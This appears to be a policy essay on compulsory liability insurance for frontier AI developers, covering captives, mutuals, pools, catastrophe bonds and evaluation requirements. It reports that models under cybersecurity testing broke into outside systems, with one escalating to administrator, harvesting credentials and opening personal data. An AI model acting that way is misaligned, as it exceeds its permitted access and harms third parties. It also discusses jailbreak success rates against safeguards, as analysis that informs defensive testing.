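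California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, does not fill the gap. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties do not compensate victims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If an insurance mandate carried the same maximum fine, a developer could easily find paying it cheaper than buying the insurance.

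The Trump administration has backed liability over regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

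Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage. Fault could lie with the developer, who shaped the model, or with the customer, who gave it instructions and access. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said it was unsettled whether developers have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

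An insurance mandate cannot make up for a lack of liability. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that group's proposals for frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to a passage that presented insurance as a way to make companies bear the costs they impose on others. They argued that a company without liability has no reason to buy the insurance, and that if a state requires it to buy anyway, the insurance will no longer track the risk.

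Suppose a model has a 1% chance this year of causing $1 billion of harm to third parties, an expected harm of $10 million. If courts would always make the developer pay, an insurer covering the full amount expects to pay $10 million. A $1 million evaluation that leads to fixes and halves the risk would save it $5 million, so the insurer will demand one. If victims would win only one case in twenty, the insurer expects to pay $500,000. The same evaluation would then save it only $250,000, a quarter of its cost, so a sensible insurer would skip it even though the model is just as dangerous.

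Legislators can therefore weaken an insurance scheme by reducing developers' liability, even if they leave the scheme itself unchanged. Weil and Arnold mention new safe harbours, which protect developers from lawsuits if they follow certain procedures, and federal laws that override state liability. Trout would instead pair insurance with liability that does not depend on fault, or that falls on one party alone. The hospital would then not have to prove carelessness, and the developer and its customer could not spend years blaming each other. Insurers would probably also find such liability easier to price.

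### The judgment-proof problem

Even when liability is clear, the threat of damages does not fully deter a company that could not pay them. Such a company is called judgment-proof.

If a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, which makes it worthwhile for society. The developer would still turn it down, because its own expected loss would fall by only $50 million a year.

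This problem is the standard argument for compulsory insurance, but the argument applies poorly to the richest developers. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering. Not all of the $81 billion from the offering went to the company, since the filing shows that existing shareholders were selling too. A developer with $131 billion could pay for the $100 billion disaster in the example, so it would be worth its while to buy the $200 million safeguard. Anthropic is judgment-proof only against harms larger than it can pay for. Such harms are still a real concern, since Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

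The cash may also be less available than it looks. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and Mills puts them at $750 billion. Mills adds that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. A disaster that produced $100 billion of claims would probably also drive away customers. The company could then go bankrupt, leaving victims to share its remaining assets with the cloud companies.

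A smaller developer with $300 million in assets fits the textbook case much better, because it has the same $300 million to lose whether its model does $1 billion of harm or $50 billion. Trout also describes a related distortion, charity hazard, where a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it. That could affect the largest developers more, if so many businesses depended on them that a government felt unable to let them fail.

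### Self-insurance and captives

Large companies often self-insure, meaning they pay for their own losses. Anthropic seems to have done this in part when it agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Sellers reports its insurance did not fully cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company has since warned investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

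One advantage of self-insurance is that it creates no moral hazard. A developer that pays every claim itself has good reason to prevent claims, up to the point where it would run out of money. But self-insurance gives no one outside the company the power to block a model's release.

A captive looks more like insurance. It is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The developer sets up the captive, gives it some capital and gets it licensed in a place that welcomes captives, such as Vermont or Bermuda. The developer then pays premiums to the captive, which issues a real policy and pays claims from its reserves. The captive may pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies.

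Companies have good reasons to use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can cover risks that no other insurer will, and it sets money aside before a loss happens, whereas a developer that self-insures without one might spend the money on computers. But the captive's managers answer to the developer, which could replace them if they refused to cover a model that had failed its safety evaluations. If they do cover it and a claim comes in, the loss stays within the same corporate group. A captive can therefore satisfy a law that requires a certificate of insurance without giving the public an independent judgment of the risk. Reinsurers might provide one, but only if the captive uses them.

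### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares two designs for a mandate. Much of the difference between them is whether a developer could comply without convincing an outsider that its model was safe.

One option is a broad, shallow requirement for about $100 million of cover that lets insurers exclude types of loss and accepts captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. This would be a formality for Anthropic. It could put $100 million, less than a thousandth of the cash it held in October, into a captive and have the captive write a policy that excluded mass-casualty attacks. It would then meet the requirement and could release its next model without any new evaluation.

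Trout prefers a mandate that requires about $2 billion of cover for a narrow set of named catastrophic risks. The insurer could not be the developer's own captive (an insurer it owns), so a developer could not meet the requirement by moving money between its own accounts. Trout hopes this design would also lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.

The argument for a narrow mandate comes from Trout's account of when insurance makes people safer. Insurance creates moral hazard, which an insurer can counter by charging riskier customers more, monitoring them, requiring safeguards or refusing cover. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard, and it has the most room to help where companies were taking too little care without it. Companies are less likely to neglect ordinary product failures, because customers notice when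 a model writes bad code and buy from someone else. Compulsory insurance against bad code would therefore add moral hazard and correct very little. But a hospital attacked by a stranger using the model may never have been a customer, and it cannot punish the developer by leaving.

The size of the mandate is harder to defend on the usual grounds. If the aim is to ensure that victims get paid, $2 billion of cover does little at Anthropic, which could have paid that sum with about 1.5% of its cash. It would do much more for victims of the developer with $300 million. The cover would also run out at only twice SB 53's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is $1 billion (or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries).

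For the richest developers, then, the case must rest on the insurer's scrutiny. Trout gives reasons to think they take too little care even when they can pay for the harm they cause. They are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Safety research is costly up front and rivals benefit from the results, so each company has a reason to leave it to the others. A disaster at one company would also damage the reputation of all of them, and most of that damage would fall on its rivals. An insurer with $2 billion at stake doesn't share in the profits from that race, and it has more to lose from a careless examination than most auditors would.

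### The case for compulsion, and the objections

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Weil, makes one of the fullest cases for building AI policy around liability. It proposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. To address harms too large for anyone to insure or pay for, it also proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

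Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for damage and leaves them to find the cheapest way to pollute less. They think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but a court can add up the harm afterwards. Legislators therefore don't have to know today which safeguards work, because liability leaves developers, who know most about their models, to work that out.

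Courts act after the harm, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left who can pay. Compulsory insurance moves some of the scrutiny to before release, because someone must first put a price on the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for insurers over private auditors whom developers choose and pay, because those auditors have a conflict of interest, while insurers would put their own capital behind their assessments. Developers would choose and pay their insurers too, and cyber insurers competed for years by asking fewer questions. But an insurer that asks too few questions eventually loses money on claims, although in cyber insurance this took until about 2020.

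The cost of cover would mostly be a problem for small developers. If an insurer charged 5% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $100 million a year, which is a little over half a day's revenue for Anthropic. For a start-up with sales of $50 million, it would be two years' revenue, before paying for any evaluations, so the mandate would protect the largest developers from new competitors. Legislators could exempt small companies, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties with a revenue threshold of $500 million. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and small companies are the least able to pay for the damage. An exemption based on what the model can do would be safer, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied.

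A mandate could also halt releases for reasons unrelated to the model. When cyber cover was scarce, some organisations could not get it however good their security was. If the same happened in AI, a developer with excellent evaluations would have to wait until insurers were willing to offer cover again. And if Anthropic is right that the industry may lack capacity, a mandate that required too much cover would amount to a ban. Supporters can answer that nobody should release a model that nobody will insure, which is persuasive when insurers refuse one model after examining it, but much less so when they refuse every developer. The obvious remedies have drawbacks, since government-backed cover would move the loss to taxpayers and letting developers post their own money would bring back self-insurance.

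Trout also considers the objection that insurance would crowd out public regulation. A legislature that had passed an insurance mandate might consider the problem dealt with. The American administration already uses liability as a reason not to make new rules, even without such a mandate.

A more basic objection is that a state able to block a release for lack of insurance could instead block it for failing a safety test, without involving insurers. Ortutay reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for something similar. He wants compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a block on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An insurer would add a tester that has its own money at risk and can change its requirements without waiting for a new law. That would be very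 useful if the government lacks the staff to set and update the tests. Otherwise, insurers seem more useful as a second check than as the ones who decide whether a model is released.

American legislators have so far shown more interest in licensed private auditors than in insurance. AI Frontiers describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, California's failed SB 813 and a new pilot scheme in Connecticut, all built around such auditors. SB 813 would also have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, leaving an insurer with less to insure. Among official texts, a European Parliament resolution of October 2020 probably comes closest to an insurance mandate. It proposed compulsory liability insurance for operators of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission left this out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, and abandoned the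 directive in 2025.

### Training, internal use or public release

A requirement to hold liability cover is easiest to enforce at public release, since everybody can see when a company starts selling a model. But a requirement that starts then would come too late for any harm the model does while its developer is still testing it.

Anthropic's filing shows that testing can affect outsiders. Mills reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, but the owners of those systems could still have suffered losses.

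These incidents happened during the kind of test that an insurer would demand. An insurer that asks for more capability evaluations therefore increases this risk, and cover that began only on the day of release would exclude earlier testing.

Requiring cover before training starts creates a different problem, because there is no finished model to evaluate. An insurer could still examine how well the developer isolates its experiments, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and what went wrong last time. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff to that work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic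 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause on general release. A law would have to specify whether it restricts training or release, because a ban on release would let training go ahead. A regulator enforcing a ban on training may not know when training has begun, since it is outside the company.

Internal use falls between the two. By then the developer has a model it can test, and its staff are about to give it real work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Two weeks might be enough for an insurer to read evaluation results, but hardly enough to commission new evaluations.

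An insurer could also extend cover in stages, first to training and testing if the developer isolated its experiments well enough, then to staff use after capability evaluations, and finally to public release after safeguard evaluations. This would require more negotiation and give a developer in a hurry more chances to look for a less strict insurer. But if the mandate applied only to release, a developer could use its strongest model internally, without insurance, for as long as it liked.

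## Finding an insurer able to carry frontier AI risk

A frontier developer that needed $2 billion of cover for catastrophic harm in late 2026 would probably find nobody willing to sell it. Ordinary insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their standard policies. Specialist insurers cover AI, but for much smaller amounts, and mostly for businesses that use it. A legislature that wanted Trout's mandate would also have to work out who would provide the insurance.

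### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most business policies contain no reference to AI. If an accountant's AI tool gives a client bad advice, the accountant's professional liability policy will probably pay, simply because no clause excludes it. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, was silent in March 2026. Nobody had charged for it. (AIUC led the report, and its 37 authors include staff of Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurers QBE and Generali.)

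Insurers want the option of ending silent cover. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, more than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI, most of them using templates that became available in January 2026. The news site The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. (CSIS is a Washington think tank. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI verifiers, sponsored the paper.)

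Regulatory approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't change any policy by itself. AIG, for instance, has an exclusion ready but says it has no current plans to use it. Most AI exposure can therefore remain silently covered even after regulators have approved most of the requests. The law firm Fenwick warns that cover may also shrink less visibly, as insurers independently narrow definitions in several kinds of policy and leave gaps between them.

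According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber. For businesses that use AI, they are probably right. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, an agency that writes policies for insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers AI errors and underperformance up to $25 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage to customers that pass its own certification, including the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. New firms keep entering the market. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) profiles one of them, Harbor, which was founded to insure AI agents.

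Insurance for AI risk is still patchy. Aon found that insurers have mostly changed policy wording and launched selective products, without creating a broad new class of cover, TechInformed reports. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and sorts the threats into four groups: insured, silent, excluded, and beyond conventional private insurance. These groupings are based on insurers' public statements, so a policyholder with an actual claim might fare better or worse.

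A $25 million limit would be ample for Marlow Parts if its AI sales agent quoted the wrong price on some tractor parts, but a frontier developer needs far more. The largest reported policy is OpenAI's, which the Financial Times put at up to $300 million in October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount. Even $300 million of ordinary cover would probably pay nothing for the disasters that a mandate is meant to insure against. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

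The contract between developer and customer affects which of the two markets covers a loss. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the last twelve months' fees, although it promises more for copyright claims. Suppose Marlow pays OpenAI $30,000 a year for its agent, and a fault in the underlying model costs Marlow $400,000. OpenAI would owe at most $30,000, and Marlow would claim the rest from its own insurer. But Trout and colleagues consider losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the model uninsurable for now, and advise insurers to exclude them. If Marlow's insurer took that advice, Marlow would bear at least $370,000 itself.

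### Why ordinary pooling fails

Insurers have good reason to exclude such failures. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of losing the full amount this year. The insurer expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the losses are unrelated, a year with more than 130 claims is very unlikely, so the insurer can pay its claims in almost any year with about $30 million on top of its premiums.

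Now suppose that all 10,000 companies depend on one AI model, and that the 1% is the chance of the model failing everywhere at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one, so it needs about $9.9 billion on top of its premiums. If investors want a 5% annual return for putting their money at risk, the insurer must pay them $1.5 million a year in the first case and $495 million in the second. Before expenses, the premium rises from about 1% of the limit to about 6%, although no policyholder has become riskier.

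Real AI users fall between these cases. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a serious fault at one of them could affect a large share of an insurer's customers.

Insuring the developers themselves is difficult even without a shared fault, because there are so few of them. American insurers had 5.84 million cyber policies in 2025, while a mandate for frontier developers might produce five. If each developer had a 1% chance a year of a $2 billion loss, the market would average one claim every 20 years. Premiums that only covered the expected loss would total $100 million a year. If the first claim came at the end of the third year, the insurer would have collected $300 million to pay a $2 billion loss.

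A large insurer can use the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as AI liability and hurricanes, which is how it can afford to insure rare disasters. Sharing capital helps less with AI because one incident could trigger claims on several kinds of policy at once. If criminals used a model to attack thousands of companies, the insurer might have to pay under the developer's liability policy and the victims' cyber and property policies in the same month.

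Insurers also have little information about what they would be covering. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restrict access to their strongest models and public tests have become too easy.

### Shared losses in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have faced a milder form of this problem for years. If a large cloud company has an outage, thousands of its customers stop work at the same time. Insurers cover some of that risk but limit it, usually by paying only for outages that last more than several hours and by setting a lower maximum payout than for other losses. Trout cites estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike failure cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, which they could afford.

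State attacks have caused insurers more trouble. Merck's property insurers refused its $1.4 billion NotPetya claim, arguing that the attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, was an act of war. Merck won in the lower courts, and the insurers settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

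Even with such exclusions, the worst plausible losses are large relative to the market. Trout cites an estimate by Coalition that a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States, about three years of American cyber premiums.

Insurers' limits and exclusions do at least as much to contain cyber losses as the nature of the risk does. CSIS argues that the losses are naturally contained, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. That is hard to reconcile with the CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS itself uses to show how one supplier's fault can hit thousands of businesses. Limits and exclusions wouldn't help a mandate to insure catastrophic AI risk, since an insurer that excluded catastrophes would have little reason to examine a model for them. Trout's version of the mandate would forbid such exclusions.

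### What cover would cost

Trout has talked to insurers about cover on those terms and expects that a few large ones might sell limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at about 6–10% of the limit per year. Trout expects no insurer to offer limits much above $500 million, but Trout's preferred mandate requires $2 billion.

Cyber premiums are usually between 0.05% and 0.5% of the coverage limit, though unusually complex risks can cost ten times as much to insure. Marlow's premium of $25,000 for $2 million of cover is 1.25%, which is above the usual range. At the usual rates, $300 million of cover costs between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year. At Trout's rates for frontier AI, it would cost $18 million to $30 million.

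Insurers who charge a 6% premium may think the chance of disaster is well below 6%, because the premium also covers the cost of capital. In the shared-model example, the chance was 1% and the cost of capital made up most of the price. It is unclear how many insurers Trout spoke to. The conversations also took place before the summer of 2026, when models from several developers broke into outside companies' systems during tests, so insurers might well ask for more now.

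Insurers have the money to cover frontier AI but don't yet want to risk much of it. Trout puts the spare capital of American property and liability insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and some airlines and nuclear operators already have single policies in the low billions. Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards.

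### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers set up their own mutual insurer. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and fund shared safety research. AIUC's founders, Kvist and Dattani, have inside knowledge of the developers. Fortune (2025) reports that Kvist was an early Anthropic employee and that Dattani helped run METR, a nonprofit that tests models.

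Suppose five developers each put $400 million into a mutual, and one of them then releases a model that causes $2 billion of damage. When the mutual pays, the other four lose $1.6 billion because of a competitor's mistake. Members therefore have a strong reason to inspect one another beforehand, and they employ most of the people who would know what to look for. Trout suggests that members could lend engineers to the mutual. A mutual also returns its surplus to its members, so they get back some of the money they save by preventing accidents.

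Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. In an earlier essay on AI security, Trout and colleagues describe the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Fire spread easily between the city's wooden houses, so each owner had good reason to care how the neighbours built.

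For the largest developers, though, $400 million is not much of a threat, since it is about 0.3% of the cash Anthropic held in October. The mutual's influence would have to come mostly from its power to refuse cover. If insurance were mandatory, refusing cover would stop a competitor's release. Members could abuse that power to keep out a newcomer, or they could agree to go easy on each other.

Trout also concedes that a monopoly insurer can keep its claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts in negligence cases largely judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does. The insurer may even resist improvements that would make its other policyholders look careless. The problem is worse for a mutual, because the industry owns it. Trout proposes strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm regardless of what their competitors did.

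The developers may also decline to form a mutual. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a rule that would give them a reason to form one. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the law would make the others cover the rest, whether or not they had agreed to insure each other. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another and perhaps forming mutuals, as many large American law firms have done. The developer at fault would normally have to exhaust its own money first, which limits moral hazard.

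Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size unless the formula also included evaluation results.

### A pool that insurers must join

If the developers refused to cooperate, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which regulators make insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. If 40 insurers split a $2 billion policy equally, each could lose at most $50 million, the same amount of coverage that AIUC already offers a single customer.

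Developers would pay the pool's premiums, which Trout expects to be substantially higher than a mutual's. An insurer with a fortieth of the risk wouldn't send its own engineers to examine a model, so the pool would need a permanent staff. Trout expects the pool to do less to prevent accidents than a mutual would, but more than any other kind of insurer. One clear advantage for a release gate is that the pool's owners don't compete with the applicant.

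But regulators normally create these pools to cover customers whom nobody else will insure. If the law required an AI pool to accept every developer, the pool could charge a reckless developer more but could not stop it from releasing a model. A legislature that wanted the pool to act as a gatekeeper would have to let it refuse applicants on safety grounds.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) sets out a version for AI. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

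The proposal puts the coupon at 10–14% of the money at stake. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for a novel risk. It also assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, which would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second seems low, since Anthropic takes in $10 million in about 80 minutes. The amount investors are willing to lose probably limits the size of the bonds more than the amount developers could pay.

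Bond investors would rely on a safety index, compiled from the work of testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, rather than inspect developers themselves. The coupon would depend on the index, so developers with better practices would pay less. This rewards incremental improvements in safety, but it blocks a release only if the law requires the bond and investors refuse to buy it. The proposal treats a lack of buyers as a sign that the danger may be greater than developers have assumed, though fund managers might equally decline because they don't understand the index.

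It is hard to define the disaster that should trigger the bond. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims could wait years. If it pays when someone measures a particular event, such as a model acquiring computing power without permission, it will pay quickly but perhaps for something harmless. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually move the stock market. A disaster big enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also lower the price of AI shares, so many investors would lose money on both the bond and their shares.

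### A government backstop

Only governments have enough money to cover losses above some level. A government backstop is a promise to pay for losses beyond what private insurers and the industry can bear. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private cover, an industry pool for routine losses and federal reinsurance for the worst ones. CSIS describes a different division, sketched by Trout and colleagues, in which about $500 million of private cover pays first, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. The second arrangement seems better, because ordinary insurers can already handle routine losses.

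Taxpayers pay for the top layer unless the government charges for covering it. A promise to pay $50 billion, with a 1% chance each year of being called on, is worth $500 million a year to the industry, even in years when nothing happens. CSIS therefore understates the cost when it suggests that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. If developers get the backstop free, they have less reason to avoid the disasters it covers. Trout and colleagues see this fault in the federal terrorism backstop, which they say works as a subsidy.

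Congress created that backstop in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised insurers and cost them $32.5 billion. Until then, insurers had included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, much as they now include AI. After the attacks, they excluded terrorism or raised prices enormously. By Trout's account, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

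*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that before the government promises any money, it could require insurers to price severe AI risks, as it has done for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. The estimates would be rough, but insurers would at least find out how much AI risk they had already taken on by accident.

### How nuclear insurance works

American nuclear power combines several of these arrangements. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover a serious accident on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and directed liability to the plant's operator, so victims did not have to work out which supplier was at fault. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on this coverage. If an accident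 costs more than the ANI policy pays, every reactor operator in the country owes a share of the excess. The federal government backs both layers of coverage.

Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, as a case of the government forcing insurers to offer cover. Elsewhere in the article, Trout describes insurers forming the pool in exchange for clearer liability, customers required to buy cover, and a government backstop. That sounds more like a bargain, and it suggests that a legislature might have more success offering AI insurers incentives than forcing them to provide cover.

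ANI employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. These ratings agree fairly well with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index kept by the industry's own institute, so the inspections seem to pick up real differences between plants. But ANI works alongside the Commission, which stations its own inspectors at each plant full time and can shut a reactor down, while an AI insurer would have no such regulator.

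Trout also offers evidence that nuclear insurers judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that the actual accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. This evidence is perhaps less impressive than it looks, because the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after the government's report but before the study of premiums. High premiums may also have reflected the cost of capital more than the insurers' estimate of the danger.

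After nearly seventy years of covering nuclear risk, insurers are not much more willing to take it on. They now pass less of it to reinsurers, but after inflation the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is not substantially higher than in 1957. This is a discouraging precedent for the idea that private AI cover will start at a few hundred million dollars and grow into the tens of billions.

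CSIS argues that the nuclear model fits AI poorly. There are roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, and an accident at one does local damage. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in every industry. This is a strong objection to copying Price-Anderson for companies that use AI, but a weaker one for frontier developers, who are even fewer than reactor operators and just as easy to find.

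ANI's method of inspection would be hard to apply to AI developers. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so what ANI's engineers learn on one visit is still useful on the next. A developer may replace its best model several times a year, and the new model may have abilities that nobody tested for in the old one. ANI's engineers also know which pumps and valves matter and what a worn one looks like, whereas an AI insurer would first have to decide what to inspect and what counts as a pass.

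## Turning security checklists into model evaluation requirements

Multi-factor authentication suits an insurance contract unusually well. An insurer can state in one sentence that every remote login and every administrator account must require a second proof of identity. It can check the login settings, or at least ask a yes-or-no question. A company like Marlow Parts can turn the feature on within weeks. The requirement also addresses a common cause of claims, because criminals often get in with a stolen password, though nobody has measured well how much it saved insurers.

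An AI insurer needs requirements that it can specify and check, that a developer can meet within weeks, and that bear on claims the insurer expects to pay. A vague requirement leads to a dispute after a loss about whether the developer met it. If nobody can check a requirement, developers benefit from simply answering yes. A developer that needs a year to comply will look for another insurer, and an insurer has little reason to keep enforcing a requirement that saves it no money.

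### Four candidate requirements

The answers for AI in this table are judgements, since there are hardly any claims to test them against.

| Requirement | Can the insurer specify it? | Can it check the result? | Can the developer fix a failure in weeks? | Does it bear on a common claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Yes, as a set of tasks | Yes, given a version that doesn't refuse | Rarely | No |
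| Safeguard evaluation | Only by stating how hard testers must try | Partly | Often | Not yet |
| Test of agents' unwanted actions | Yes, for a particular product | Partly | Often, by limiting what the agent may do | More than the others |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes, by audit and trial attacks | Partly | No |

Dangerous-capability evaluations are fairly easy to specify and check. The contract names a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and an assessor (the organisation that examines the model and reports to the insurer) counts how many the model completes. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs tests like this. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the institute found Anthropic's Mythos model strong at offensive cyber tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as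 good. But a developer can't fix a high score the way Marlow closed its remote-login service. Breaking into a network takes much the same skill as finding faults in a customer's own software, and customers pay for that skill.

Safeguard evaluations are harder to specify. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes outside testers who choose their own methods and try to bypass a model's protections as a malicious user might. That freedom makes the test more realistic, but it means the contract can't list the attacks in advance. The contract can only specify who the testers should be, how long they should try and what counts as success.

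Developers can often fix the problems these testers find. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that certain attacks on a company's AI product sometimes succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of testing. He said the rate often falls by 90% after the company adds filters or monitoring. The podcast's host had invested in AIUC.

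How much that improvement helps depends on how persistent the attacker is. If the success rate falls from 25% to 2.5% and each attacker tries only once, successful attacks fall by 90%. But a determined attacker who makes ten independent tries has a 94% chance of at least one success at the 25% rate, and can get the same chance at the 2.5% rate with about 114 tries. That is perhaps a day's work by hand, or a few minutes for a program. If the developer also closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, the attacker's chance of success from that account falls to 40%. A safeguard evaluation should therefore test the account checks as well as the model's refusals.

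The podcast's host raised research by Nicholas Carlini, Sander Schulhoff and others in which skilled people eventually got past every defence they attacked. Kvist accepted that there was no clear point to stop testing. A pass in a safeguard evaluation is therefore much harder to interpret than a check that multi-factor authentication is on, because it can only mean that certain people failed to break the protections with a certain amount of effort.

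Tests of unwanted actions are closer to the losses that businesses already suffer. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. The company deploying the agent restricts it to approved payment tools and caps each transaction. An independent tester then tries to make it exceed those limits, and the company records the pass mark, the findings, the repair and the retest. The repair may be as simple as lowering the cap or requiring a person to approve large refunds. On the podcast, Rajiv Dattani, another of AIUC's co-founders, cited a study by the accountants EY and put large companies' losses from AI at around a million dollars and smaller companies' at thousands or tens of thousands.

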